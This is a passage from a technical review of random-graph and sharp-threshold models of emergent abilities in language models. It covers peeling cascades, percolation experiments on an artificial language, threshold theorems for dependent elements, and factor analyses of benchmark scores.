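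The last column shows how the jump builds up. Suppose the learner is stuck and we give it one more skill. Some texts that contain this skill had exactly one other unknown skill, which the learner can now learn too. If each new skill unlocks z others on average, the total gain is 1/(1 − z), as in the cascades of Huberman and Hogg. At R = 2, z is 0.52 and the cascade soon dies out. z rises to 0.94 at R = 2.45 and reaches 1 at the threshold, where the cascade no longer stops.

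The giant component also starts when an average number of successors passes 1, but it grows smoothly because each node a search finds leaves fewer new ones to find. With 1.1 links per node, each node at first leads to an average of 1.1 new ones. Once the search has found about 9% of the nodes, enough links lead back to old nodes to bring that average below 1, and the search ends at 18%. In peeling, by contrast, each skill learned leaves fewer unknowns in the remaining texts, so the next skill unlocks more than the last one did. The number of successors therefore keeps rising after it passes 1 and doesn't fall until few skills are left to learn.

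### How much the jump depends on the details

The equation has a jump only if texts are hard enough, with c greater than e (about 2.72). Peeling can begin only with texts that contain a single skill, and these make up about 3% of the total when c is 5. When texts are simpler, learning starts early and spreads gradually.

| Skills per text (c) | Texts per skill at the jump | Skills learned before and after |
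|---|---|---|
| 2 | no jump | |
| 3 | 1.04 | 46% → 90% |
| 4 | 1.47 | 30% → 99.7% |
| 5 | 2.46 | 23% → over 99.99% |

With two skills per text, the share learned goes from 10% to 90% as R rises from 0.32 to 1.41. The curve is smooth, but this rise takes less than a fivefold increase in data. Someone comparing only models that were each trained on ten times as much text as the one before could not tell the rise from a jump.

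Real text collections mix simple and difficult material, and Liao and colleagues extend their equations to cover such mixtures. If half of the texts involve one skill on average and the other half involve five, the solution still jumps, but only after the learner has acquired 55% of the skills. If four fifths of the texts are simple, there is no jump. Easy texts keep the learner from getting stuck, so it doesn't accumulate the half-understood texts that would make a cascade possible.

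The learning rule also matters. Liao and colleagues consider a learner that can pick up two unknown skills from the same text. With five skills per text, the share of skills it has learned jumps from 31% to 91% at about R = 0.53. They also report a sudden change with four skills per text, but solving the equation gives a steep, continuous rise, with the share going from 40% at R = 0.41 to 70% at R = 0.45.

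The model can also be extended to texts that can require skills from several classes, such as mathematics and law. The equations for the classes are then coupled, and all the classes jump at the same R, which would explain why several abilities might appear together. Liao and colleagues also consider specialist skills that each depend on a random number of basic ones. With three skills per text at both stages, the learner needs more than about one general text per basic skill before specialist training helps much, and then more than about one specialist text per specialist skill.

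These results show that smoothly growing data can produce a sudden gain that isn't an artifact of scoring, but they depend on an all-or-nothing learner. The basic learner learns nothing from a text with two unknown skills, while a real language model adjusts its parameters a little on every text and may learn part of several skills at once. Liao and colleagues list partial learning among the gaps in their theory, and say it's unclear how a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, learns a skill from a text. They also assume that all skills are equally common, although real skills vary in frequency. Because R is the number of texts per skill, the theory has a threshold in the amount of data but not in the number of parameters.

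### Concepts, levels and plateaus

Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, added a layer to the graph to account for the number of parameters. In their model, the network learns concepts instead of skills through peeling, and the number of concepts it can learn is proportional to its size. Skills are built from concepts and arranged in levels, 100 of them in the worked example. To acquire a skill, the network needs at least one of the skill's concepts and all of its prerequisites on the level below.

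Nayak and Varshney then link two skills on the same level if their concepts occur together often enough in the training texts. The required number of occurrences rises from about 1 at the lowest level to about 1,100 at the highest. They assume that a network able to combine skill A with skill B, and B with C, can also combine A with C. This is a strong assumption, because someone who can write poems in French and explain tax law in French may be unable to explain tax law in a poem.

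With that assumption, any chain of links works as well as a direct link, so a network can combine all the skills in the giant component. It succeeds at a task that needs m skills with probability at least S^m, where S satisfies the same equation as before.

| Average links per skill | Share of skills in the giant component | Minimum success rate on a five-skill task |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.02% |
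| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |
| 5 | 99% | 97% |

Requiring five skills makes the curve flatter at first and steeper later, but it does not produce a jump. Exact-match scoring has much the same effect because it requires every token of an answer to be correct. Yet when Nayak and Varshney plot accuracy against model size for a task whose skills are all on one level, the curve looks like a step.

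The rise is steep mostly because of the rule for links. Each level has 1,000 skills, so skills average one link each when about one pair in a thousand is linked, and five links each when about five pairs in a thousand are linked. On the middle level, two skills are linked if they occur together at least about 33 times. The average number of joint occurrences grows in proportion to the training data, and by Nayak and Varshney's formulas about 14% more data is enough to go from one linked pair in a thousand to five. The prerequisites make the rise steeper still. A slight increase in scale therefore takes the giant component from none of the skills to nearly all of them, but only because a pair with 33 joint occurrences is linked and a pair with 32 is not. If links could vary in strength, the same increase in data might strengthen them all a little.

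The step also disappears when a task draws on skills from many levels, because the levels reach their thresholds at different sizes and accuracy is an average over them. When Nayak and Varshney spread the skill levels around a single middle value, accuracy rises smoothly. When they group the levels into three clusters, accuracy rises three times, with plateaus in between.

Nayak and Varshney conclude that a plateau indicates the possibility of further emergence as models grow. This is a useful warning against treating a flat curve as the end of progress. But the second and third rises occur because they put a second and third cluster into the task. A plateau would look the same if the rest of the task needed something that further training could never supply, so a forecaster cannot predict the next rise from the plateau alone.

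Two of the same researchers later changed the rule for links. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) found that, for a fixed amount of computing power, counting joint occurrences sometimes predicted higher accuracy when the balance between parameters and data moved away from the best one, contrary to what developers observe. In the new version, a network acquires a skill once it has learned enough of the skill's concepts, and two acquired skills are linked if all their prerequisites are in place. The model still has a giant component under the new link rule, which is a reason not to put much weight on the exact shape of the 2024 step.

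The 2025 paper also lets a network replace advanced skills with a longer series of simpler ones, as when someone who has forgotten a formula works out the answer by hand. The model size at which an ability appears then depends on how many reasoning steps the network may take, so there may be no single size threshold for that ability.

### Where the models differ, and what has been tested

| | Arora and Goyal | Liao and colleagues | Nayak and Varshney |
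|---|---|---|---|
| What is random | The skills each text needs | The skills each text needs | The concepts in each text and the skills they serve |
| What counts as an ability | Share of correct answers on texts that need a skill or group of skills | Knowing every skill in a text | Having all the skills for a task in the giant component |
| Does it jump with scale? | No | Yes, if texts are hard enough | Nearly, for skills on one level; not for a broad mix |
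| Comparison with real models | A sample chatbot dialogue | None | Chinchilla's size, data and loss |

In all three models, which skills or concepts occur together in the language is random, but the random choices of a training run are not modeled. Their curves therefore measure something somewhat different from the share of training runs that would produce an ability. Each paper derives its curve directly, without a sharp threshold theorem, and whether the curve jumps depends more on the learning rule and the scoring rule than on the graph.

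Zhao (2026) argues in *From Approximation to Emergence* that toy models of this kind should predict a curve and not merely offer an analogy. That standard is fair, and Nayak and Varshney meet it. They derive the rule that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, which Arora and Goyal have to assume, and their predicted line passes close to Chinchilla's size and amount of training data. To get this match, they set the length of a text to 800,000 tokens, roughly that of *War and Peace*, but give it only six concepts on average. The match supports the equal proportions, because these do not depend on such choices, but it is not evidence for or against a jump.

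Ellis-Mohr and colleagues compare their curves with published results for two reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, on a mathematics competition for American high-school students. They use round, plausible parameter values instead of fitting them closely. In both the theory and the data, accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of computing power, so the theory succeeds in matching a gradual improvement rather than a jump.

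*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues, 2025) applies the peeling rule to concepts that follow Zipf's law, under which a few are very common and most are rare. It derives a condition for learning all but a small fraction of them. This models a training set more realistically, but it is still a calculation and not an observation of peeling in a network.

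*SkillEval* (2026) maps which language models have mastered which skills. Of the 55 models that had mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls, 52 had also mastered divisibility rules for factorials, but only 52 of the 167 that had mastered the divisibility rules had mastered dice rolls. One version of the map, which counts a skill as mastered when a model answers more than half of its questions correctly, orders 1,325 pairs of skills. With uniform random links, nothing built into the graph puts one skill before another. Language models trained on overlapping text might still share an order by accident, but prerequisites or differences in difficulty would explain it more simply. The levels of Nayak and Varshney look more realistic in this respect than the uniform skills of Liao and colleagues.

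The theories also make different predictions about texts that combine more skills, which an experiment could test. Arora and Goyal expect such texts to be better for learning when two models have the same loss. In the peeling model, such texts delay learning when two learners have the same number of texts per skill, and they make it more abrupt. Both predictions could be true, because the comparisons hold different things fixed. Arora and Goyal knew of no study that had separated texts by quality in this way.

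The peeling prediction is more useful for the question of jumps. To test it, one could train a series of small networks on an artificial language with a known list of skills, varying the number of skills per text from two to five. If peeling describes the networks, the learning curve should rise smoothly when there are two skills per text and jump once there are around three or more. Adding simple texts should make the curve smooth again. Liao and colleagues suggest testing their theory on a small artificial language of this kind, such as a simple programming language. The closest experiment so far trained small networks on a formal language and compared them with a different random-graph threshold.

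## Has a trained network been seen to follow a random-graph threshold?

The most direct test used a small network trained on an artificial language. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2025), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues compared the network's learning curves with percolation theory, which studies how random links join into large connected pieces. An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *The Concept Percolation Hypothesis* (2024), offered the idea as a "qualitative theory". The 2025 paper derives a threshold and checks how it moves.

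### A language with a known graph

The language has 900 entities, which are its nouns, and 18,000 descriptive properties. Both divide evenly into ten classes that don't overlap. Any property of a class is valid for any entity of that class, just as any human might be tall. The researchers allowed each valid pair into the training text with probability 0.15, so most valid pairs are missing from the text and the network has to infer them.

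A grammar generates sentences of 4 to 75 words. Descriptive sentences give an entity a property. Relative sentences join a subject, a verb and an object, and only certain combinations of the three are valid. The network is a GPT-style transformer with two layers. Each training step, or iteration, uses 128 freshly generated sentences, so sentences almost never repeat. The network is trained on three tasks: writing a valid sentence, putting a shuffled sentence back in order (unscrambling), and writing a sentence that contains given words. The results are averages over three seeds.

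Learning went through three phases. After about 100 iterations the network wrote grammatical sentences. At around 1,000 iterations, the share of its sentences with a valid subject, verb and object rose from almost zero to nearly all, and its scores on the other two tasks jumped soon afterward. It still chose the right descriptive properties only slightly more than 10% of the time, and random choice among ten classes would give 10%.

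The third phase began after roughly 10,000 iterations. Descriptive accuracy left its plateau and rose gradually, in proportion to the logarithm of training time, until it reached 30% to 35%. Lubana and colleagues apply the random graph only to this phase. They link the much more abrupt gain at 1,000 iterations to the end of grammar learning, so the graph does not explain the most sudden improvement in the experiment.

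Loss on the separate tasks also dropped at the start of each phase, so exact-match scoring did not create these changes. The early gains were also clear in a score that gives credit for every correctly placed word, but the third-phase change was visible in that score only on an enlarged plot.

Lubana and colleagues argue that the network must have been inferring pairs it had not been trained on, because they estimate that a network that only memorized would score at most 20%. That limit is too low for sentences the network generates itself, since it can use pairs it has memorized. By iteration 100,000, each pair in the training text has appeared about 13 times on average, and a network that had memorized them all would generate only valid pairs.

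Testing the network on ready-made sentences gives better evidence. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), the preprint of the same paper, reports that the network assigned sentences with any valid pair almost as high a probability as sentences with pairs from its training text. Once it had learned the constraints, it assigned a much lower probability to sentences that broke them. This means it had learned something about the classes, not just a list of pairs.

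### Where the graph should join up

Suppose the training text contains sentences in which a woman eats, a student eats and a student jumps, but none in which a woman jumps. A chain of three links still runs from "woman" through "eat" and "student" to "jump". Lubana and colleagues treat every pair in the training text as an edge in a bipartite graph, where edges run only between two kinds of node, here entities and properties. They propose that the network can infer a pair once some chain connects its entity to its property. The pairs in the training text are the elements in the threshold argument.

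Take one class with E entities and K properties, and let p be the probability that the network has read a given pair. An entity leads to pK properties on average, and each of these leads to about pE further entities. A search that goes from entities to properties and back therefore multiplies the number of entities it reaches by p²EK. As in Huberman and Hogg's cascades, the threshold comes where this factor reaches 1, at

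p = 1/√(EK)

Because the class has EK possible pairs, the network has to read about √(EK) of them.

Each class in the experiment has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, which make 162,000 possible pairs. The threshold comes at about 402 pairs, or 0.25% of them. At that point, each entity has appeared with four or five properties on average, and about 80% of the properties have not appeared with any entity. The threshold is still about 402 pairs when the training text keeps only 15% of the possible pairs, or 24,300. For all ten classes together, the threshold is 4,025 pairs, the square root of 900 × 18,000.

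As in an ordinary random graph, the giant component then grows continuously from zero. The equations for large bipartite graphs give the following sizes.

| Pairs read in a class | Entities in the giant component | Properties in the giant component | Possible pairs with both members in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 402 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 600 | 78% | 23% | 18% |
| 800 | 95% | 35% | 33% |
| 1,600 | over 99% | 59% | 59% |
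| 4,000 | over 99% | 89% | 89% |

The theory thus predicts a plateau followed by a steady rise, as in the third phase. But the network improved more slowly than the theory predicts. Ten times as many pairs should connect almost nine tenths of the class, while roughly ten times as much training brought the network to only about a third.

### Did the transition move as predicted?

The theory predicts that the time to the transition grows as the square root of the number of properties if the number of entities stays fixed. To test this, Lubana and colleagues trained networks on languages with between 14,800 and 38,800 properties. Over this 2.6-fold range, the time should increase by a factor of 1.6. It would increase by a factor of 2.6 if the network just had to memorize a fixed share of the pairs.

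Dividing the iterations on each learning curve by the square root of the number of properties made the transition points line up for two measures: how often the network wrote a valid descriptive pair, and how much probability it gave to a valid property. The transition points for grammar and the relative constraints did not move as the number of properties changed, which is a useful check because extra descriptive properties should not affect them.

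The agreement is approximate. The transition time should grow as the number of properties to the power 0.5, but for the probability measure the best exponent was between 0.5 and 1.0. A second way of plotting the curves put it nearer to 0.5. The researchers judged the exponent from the plots because they found it hard to define the transition point with a formula for these measures.

Unscrambling descriptive sentences gave an exponent of 1.5, which means a delay of more than fourfold over the same range. For this task, Lubana and colleagues could also locate the bend in each curve by fitting two straight lines, which gave an exponent of 1.4. When they doubled the number of entities, the exponent became 2.0. The theory explains none of these values. They suggest that the network needs extra time to learn the procedure for unscrambling, and leave the explanation to later work. The exponent for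 this task also depended on the measure used. It was about 0.5 for the rank that the network gave to valid properties and 2.0 for the loss on whole sentences.

The theory also places the transition far too early. About a quarter of the sentences are descriptive, so the network sees 32 of them per iteration and passes 4,025 pairs after about 130 iterations. The observed transition came closer to 10,000 iterations. The network may need to see a pair several times to learn it, or it may be unable to follow long chains. The paper notes that the match with percolation is exact only if the number of inference steps is unlimited. Adding either explanation to the theory delays the predicted transition, but also changes how far it should move.

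| What the network needs | Predicted transition with 18,000 properties | Predicted delay when properties grow 2.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| One reading per pair, chains of any length | 130 iterations | 1.6 times |
| One reading per pair, chains of three links | 1,000 iterations | 1.9 times |
| Four readings per pair, chains of any length | 7,300 iterations | 2.3 times |

In the second row, the transition is the point where an average pair has one chain of three links. In the third row, the delay is larger because four readings of the same pair become rarer when there are more pairs. The version of the theory that gets the time about right therefore fits the reported exponent worse. A network in which only one reading in 80 had a lasting effect would fit both the time and the exponent, but nobody has measured how many readings a pair needs. The experiment is moderate evidence that the transition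 moves like a random-graph threshold, but it provides no evidence that the theory can predict when the transition will happen.

### Connected data are not enough

More iterations give the network both more pairs and more adjustments to its parameters, so the experiment does not show which of the two caused the transition. Ma (2026), in *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States*, separated them in a different task. A small transformer learned parity, which is whether an 11-digit string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. There are 2,048 such strings. Ma treats each possible value of the first five digits, and each possible value of the last six, as a node, so that each training string is an edge between two nodes. Once these edges connect all 96 nodes, the training data determine the parity of every string, provided the learner knows that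 the answer combines one contribution from each part.

Ma took 25 networks trained on the same 64 strings, made two copies of each, and trained both copies further. One copy received 1,216 new strings and the other received the same number of repeats. The new strings connected the whole graph before the first update, but after 25 updates the copies that received them got fewer than 2% of those strings entirely right. These copies became clearly more accurate than the others only at update 400. In separate runs on 1,280 strings, accuracy on unseen strings often collapsed after the network had learned the task, then usually recovered, although the graph had not changed.

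One result suggested a link between the graph and the network. Ma measured how many independent patterns it takes to describe a network's answers, a number that is 1 for the true parity rule. Adding up to 64 new strings raised this number, and adding 192 or more lowered it. The nodes for the first five digits typically become connected between those two points, after about 76 additions. Ma expects the reversal and the connection to shift together for longer strings, and checking this would be a good test of whether the match is a coincidence.

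A network may also have to build a mechanism before it can use connected data. Attention is the part of a transformer that lets it use particular earlier words when it processes the current one. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities appeared abruptly when a network learned an attention pattern the task needed, and that the timing depended on the starting weights. Copying a learned pattern into an earlier version of the network could make the ability appear in that version. In Lubana and colleagues' network, attention from the descriptive words to their subject strengthened substantially only after about 30,000 iterations.

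*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports that repeating data made such a transition come sooner, while replacing Adam, the usual method for adjusting parameters, with a simpler one made it come much later. Neither change adds an edge to a graph of the data the network has been trained on. These experiments used different tasks, but it would be easy to train two networks on the same sentences from the artificial language, in the same order, one with each method. If their transitions came at different times, the graph alone could not determine when the transition happens.

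Some transitions do not resemble percolation. In the character-level model of *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, errors temporarily increased before the model improved. Adding edges never shrinks a graph's largest component, so percolation does not explain this increase.

### From an artificial language to natural text

The pairs in the artificial language were chosen independently and with equal probability, and the network read them at random. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can follow a random graph when its data contain one, not whether natural language contains such a graph.

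The separation of the classes matters most. A chain of links is reliable in the artificial language because no property belongs to two classes. In English, people and buildings can both be tall, and people and telephones can both ring. A few such shared properties would join the classes into one component, and a chain from "telephone" to "walk" would then not show whether telephones walk. A network would have to take into account the number and length of the chains, which is a different problem from percolation.

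Uneven frequencies would change the threshold too. Lubana and colleagues derive a general formula in which the threshold is lower when some nodes have many more links than others. Suppose that a tenth of the properties in a class applied to all 90 entities and the rest to five each, with the same total number of pairs. The threshold would then fall from about 402 pairs to about 190, according to their formula. If the number of links per node varies widely enough, the giant component also grows more slowly just above the threshold, which would make the change harder to notice.

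No work published in 2025 or 2026 seems to test this threshold on natural text. The nearest match to the phases is *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026). It identifies three phases in how language models learn to compare entities, and shows in controlled experiments that the mix of training data determines which phases occur and when. The same phases appear in OLMo 2 models, which are trained on natural text, at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. This supports the general idea that data statistics govern the timing, but the paper draws no conclusions about a graph threshold.

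A random-graph formula has fitted the training of a language model on real documents, but the formula describes a smooth curve. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), a program rewrote a set of documents as new text about pairs of entities, and a model was trained on growing amounts of that text. The paper's theory predicts that knowledge approaches its limit as a mixture of exponentials, and the measured scores followed that shape. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same theory, states that each relation is assumed to appear in the original documents independently with probability p. In the theory, p stays fixed as the amount of rewritten text grows, so the graph never crosses its threshold.

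Other studies connect graphs and neural networks more loosely. *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond* (2025) simulates a network of 8,000 concepts and finds a sharp transition that resembles the training of a real language model, but it assumes the concept network rather than measuring it. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) studies questions that require chaining several facts. It calculates how many entities a body of knowledge needs before each relation has enough inferable facts, and checks the formula on a randomly generated graph. This check confirms the count but doesn't test how a neural network behaves. Brill (2025), in *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, uses percolation to model data in general and claims only qualitative agreement with what researchers find inside neural networks.

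Lubana and colleagues suggest looking for the regularities behind emergent abilities in Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. Researchers could test for percolation by extracting the entity–property pairs that a model had read by each saved copy, finding when the graph of a class joined up, and checking whether the model began to accept unread pairs at that point. The extracted graph would also show how far real pairs depart from pairs chosen by independent coin tosses.

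## Are skills acquired independently of one another?

Lubana and colleagues designed the elements of their artificial language to be independent, but real skills look less so. A model that can multiply can usually add, and *SkillEval* found that, for one pair of skills, nearly every model that had mastered the first had also mastered the second. The formula that equates the slope of f with the sum of the influences fails when the elements are dependent. Mathematicians have extended the sharp threshold theorems to some kinds of dependence, but the extensions require an assumption about how the system grows.

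### Theorems for elements that support one another

*Influence and sharp-threshold theorems for monotonic measures* (Graham and Grimmett, 2005) replaces independence with a weaker condition. Given the states of all the other elements, the chance that an element is present must never fall when more of the others are present. Elements that meet this condition are positively associated in a strong sense, and independent elements meet it trivially.

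The random-cluster model, a random graph from physics, is the standard example. It multiplies each graph's probability by a number q for every separate piece in the graph. If q is 4, an edge that would otherwise have a 50% chance of being present has only a 20% chance when its ends are not already connected, because adding it would merge two pieces into one. Each edge therefore makes others more likely. *Sharp thresholds for the random-cluster and Ising models* (2009) notes that the model meets the condition whenever q is at least 1.

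Dependent elements also need a different measure of influence. Graham and Grimmett use the conditional influence, the probability of the property when the element is present minus its probability when the element is absent. This equals the probability that the element is pivotal if the elements are independent, but the two can be very different if they are dependent. In one of their examples, a hidden coin toss first sets the probability of every element to either 1/3 or 2/3, and the elements are then drawn independently. A single element is almost never pivotal for the property "more than half are present", because the share present is close to either 1/3 or 2/3. But an element's presence makes it more likely that the hidden probability is 2/3, so its conditional influence is about 1/3.

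The proof represents dependent elements with independent random numbers. It takes the elements one at a time and draws a number between 0 and 1 for each. The element is present if its number is high enough, and the cutoff depends on which earlier elements are present. Because the elements support one another, raising a number never removes a later element. The property is therefore monotone in these independent numbers, so by an older theorem at least one of them has a large influence. Finally, the proof shows that each element's conditional influence is at least as large as that of its number.

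To obtain a threshold, something has to increase. Graham and Grimmett multiply the probability of each possible collection by w for every element present and by 1 − w for every element absent, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. They call this weight p, but here p remains the density. If both the system and the property are symmetric, then

f′(w) ≥ c · [p(1 − p) / (w(1 − w))] · min(f, 1 − f) · log n

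Here c is a positive constant and min(f, 1 − f) is the smaller of f and 1 − f. If the elements start as independent fair coins, then w equals p, the factor in square brackets is 1, and the bound has the same form as the one for independent elements.

Duminil-Copin, Raoufi and Tassion (2017), in *Sharp phase transition for the random-cluster and Potts models via decision trees*, do without symmetry. They consider an algorithm that examines elements one by one, choosing each according to what it has found so far, until it knows whether the property holds. If the algorithm rarely needs to examine any particular element, the property must depend on many elements together. Their inequality is

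f(1 − f) ≤ δ₁ · cov₁ + δ₂ · cov₂ + … + δₙ · covₙ

where δᵢ is the probability that the algorithm examines element i, and covᵢ is the covariance between that element and the property. In the reweighted system, the slope f′(w) is the sum of these covariances divided by w(1 − w). So if the algorithm examines no element with a probability above 1%, the logarithm of the odds grows at a rate of at least 400, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes at most 0.011 of w. The inequality is little help for "more than half are present", because any algorithm has to examine at least half of the elements.

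*Influences in Mixing Measures* (Koehler, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2023) extends the influence theorems to systems in which each element interacts directly with only a limited number of others and correlations fade with distance. A simple case shows why such local dependence has a limited effect on the threshold. Suppose a network has 10,000 elements but learns them in clumps of 100, acquiring each clump all at once. The window for "more than half are present" is then the same as for 100 independent elements, from about 0.44 to 0.57, which is ten times as wide as for 10,000 independent elements. If the clumps stay the same size while the network grows, the window still shrinks toward zero.

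### Weight is not density

Both theorems for positively associated elements concern systems that grow by reweighting. In the work of Duminil-Copin and colleagues, each edge present contributes its own factor, which increases with a parameter that plays the role of w. Reweighting differs from simply making each element more likely, as the hidden-coin example shows.

With 10,000 elements and w = 1/2, the hidden value is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. A collection drawn with the value 2/3 has about 3,300 more elements than one drawn with the value 1/3, so a tiny increase in w, compounded over thousands of elements, makes the larger collections much more likely. The probability that more than half of the elements are present rises from 10% to 90% as w increases from 0.49984 to 0.50016. That window is about 40 times narrower than it would be if the elements were independent.

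If the hidden coin instead stays fair and both of its values rise together, each element is present with probability p − 1/6 or p + 1/6. At p = 1/2 this is the same system as before. The higher value passes one half when p reaches 1/3, but the lower value does so only when p reaches 2/3. Between those points, the coin alone determines whether more than half of the elements are present, so the window runs from about 0.33 to 0.67 however many elements there are.

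The narrow window in w is consistent with this, because reweighting changes the odds of the hidden coin. The density rises from 0.37 to 0.63 while w rises by only 0.0003, so the reweighted system also has a wide window when measured by density.

The slope formula implies that, in a system that grows by reweighting, the probability of any property can rise at most 1/(2σ) times as fast as the density. Here σ is the standard deviation of the share of elements present across random collections. For 10,000 independent elements at p = 1/2, σ is 0.005 and the limit is 100. In the hidden-coin example, σ is about 1/6 and the limit is about 3, whatever the number of elements.

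This matters for the second premise of the argument about AI, that the density rises smoothly. If more training acted like a weight, and if the elements strongly supported one another, that premise could be false and abilities could still arrive suddenly, because the elements would be acquired suddenly. The jump in Liao and colleagues' peeling model is of this kind, although their derivation uses a learning rule rather than a weight. But such an argument has to show that scale acts on each element separately, as the theorems assume, in addition to showing positive association.

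### A shared cause

A smoother version of the hidden coin shows how much dependence it takes to remove a sharp threshold. Suppose an element is present when

√ρ · Z + √(1 − ρ) · ε > t

Z and ε are standard normal random numbers. Each element has its own ε, but all the elements share one Z, which might represent how well a training run's settings happened to suit the task. The scores on the left-hand side for any two elements have correlation ρ, which is between 0 and 1. Lowering the bar t raises the density.

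With very many elements, the ε's average out, and more than half of the elements are present exactly when √ρ · Z is greater than t. The density is Φ(−t) and the probability of the property is Φ(−t/√ρ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. Neither formula depends on the number of elements.

| Correlation ρ | Window with 10,000 elements | Window with a million elements |
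|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.494 to 0.506 | 0.4994 to 0.5006 |
| 0.001 | 0.483 to 0.517 | 0.484 to 0.516 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 to 0.66 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 to 0.74 | 0.26 to 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 to 0.82 | 0.18 to 0.82 |

In the top row, the window narrows as 1/√n, the rate that *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) gives for majority votes. In the other rows, adding elements soon stops narrowing the window. At ρ = 0.25, the steepest slope is 2, compared with about 80 for 10,000 independent elements. The window is then about as wide as in a majority vote among five to seven independent people.

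A correlation of 0.25 is modest, but it matters because every pair of elements has it. At p = 1/2, two independent elements are both present 25% of the time, compared with 29% for two elements that share this Z. A researcher who looked at only a few pairs could easily miss the difference.

Changing the pass mark moves the window without making it narrow. If the ability requires 90% of the elements, the window at ρ = 0.25 runs from 0.68 to 0.96, compared with 0.896 to 0.904 for 10,000 independent elements.

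This system satisfies Graham and Grimmett's condition, since finding some elements present always makes the others more likely. Their theorem doesn't apply to its growth because lowering t makes every element easier to acquire but leaves the distribution of Z unchanged. Counting Z as a random input shows the same problem, because the system then has 10,001 independent inputs and Z alone nearly decides the outcome, much like the dictator in voting theory.

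A shared cause therefore matters only if it varies between training runs at the same scale. If Z differed between small and large models but was the same in every run of a given size, it would only help determine the density.

### Scores on different tests rise together

Most of the evidence about dependence between skills comes from test scores. Researchers apply factor analysis to these scores, looking for a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations among them. Psychologists developed the method after finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

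Language models show the same pattern. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 models on 12 tests and found a mean correlation of 0.73 between tests. Their general factor, the hidden variable common to all the tests, correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. A comparison with random data gave no reason to add a second factor.

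Smaller or differently chosen samples have produced more factors. Zhu cites an analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks that found three factors, and another of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that found eight. The number depends partly on the rule for deciding which factors to keep, so it is a poor guide to how many independent skills a model has.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the general factor appears to be weakening. Krakauer grouped models by release date and calculated how much of the variance in their scores on four benchmarks was explained by the first principal component, the best single summary of the scores. The share was 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for seven released over the next six months, and 64% for four released after that. Krakauer suggests that models specialised as developers began to train them for long chains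 of reasoning.

Krakauer acknowledges that the last figure is too uncertain to support a trend. With only four models, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance on average even if the four benchmarks were unrelated, because a single component can fit so few points well by chance. The share stayed above 90% as Krakauer added the models to the sample one by one.

Zhu's larger and later sample also shows little sign of a collapse. It consists of 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) with scores on all 12 benchmarks in July 2026. The mean correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, every pair was positively correlated, and the first principal component explained 79% of the variance. The percentages are not directly comparable with Krakauer's because the tests differ and Zhu's sample mixes models of different ages. The general factor may have weakened,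 but there is little evidence that it has.

### Correlation across sizes and at a fixed size

Models that acquire elements independently can still have highly correlated scores on different tests, so high correlations do not refute independence. Suppose two tests each measure 100 different elements, and each model acquires every element independently with a probability p that increases with its size. If p is spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, the correlation between the two tests is about 0.85. Large models do well on both tests and small ones do badly on both, even though no element affects any other.

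If all the models had the same p, the correlation would be zero. If p ranged only from 0.45 to 0.55, it would be about 0.25. This could also explain Krakauer's result. Models released within a few months of one another may have differed less in overall ability than earlier ones, which would lower the correlations even without any specialisation.

The sharp threshold theorems allow p to differ between models, but they require skills to be independent among models with the same p. Several researchers have tried to remove the effect of scale or progress from the scores, which comes closer to comparing models with the same p.

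| Study | Trend removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Model size | Mean correlation of 19 tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | Mean correlation of 5 benchmarks | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tested whether scores on different tasks remain correlated after adjusting for model size. The data were scores of models from a public leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult part of BIG-Bench. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of the number of parameters, then calculated how strongly deviations from the curves correlated between tasks. Size explained about half of the variation in scores on the task it predicted best and 12% on the one it predicted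 worst. After the adjustment, three quarters of the mean correlation between tasks remained.

Zhu uses release date as a rougher substitute for scale because developers do not publish the parameter counts of most leading models. The estimated drop in the first factor's share is 14.9 points, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are consistent with no drop. In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models, the first component still explained 77% of the variance after the adjustment, down from 90%.

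Two models with 7 billion parameters may differ in the amount and quality of their training text, and better text can raise the density of many elements at once. Removing the effect of parameter count does not remove these differences, so the remaining correlation cannot be treated as the ρ of the shared-cause example.

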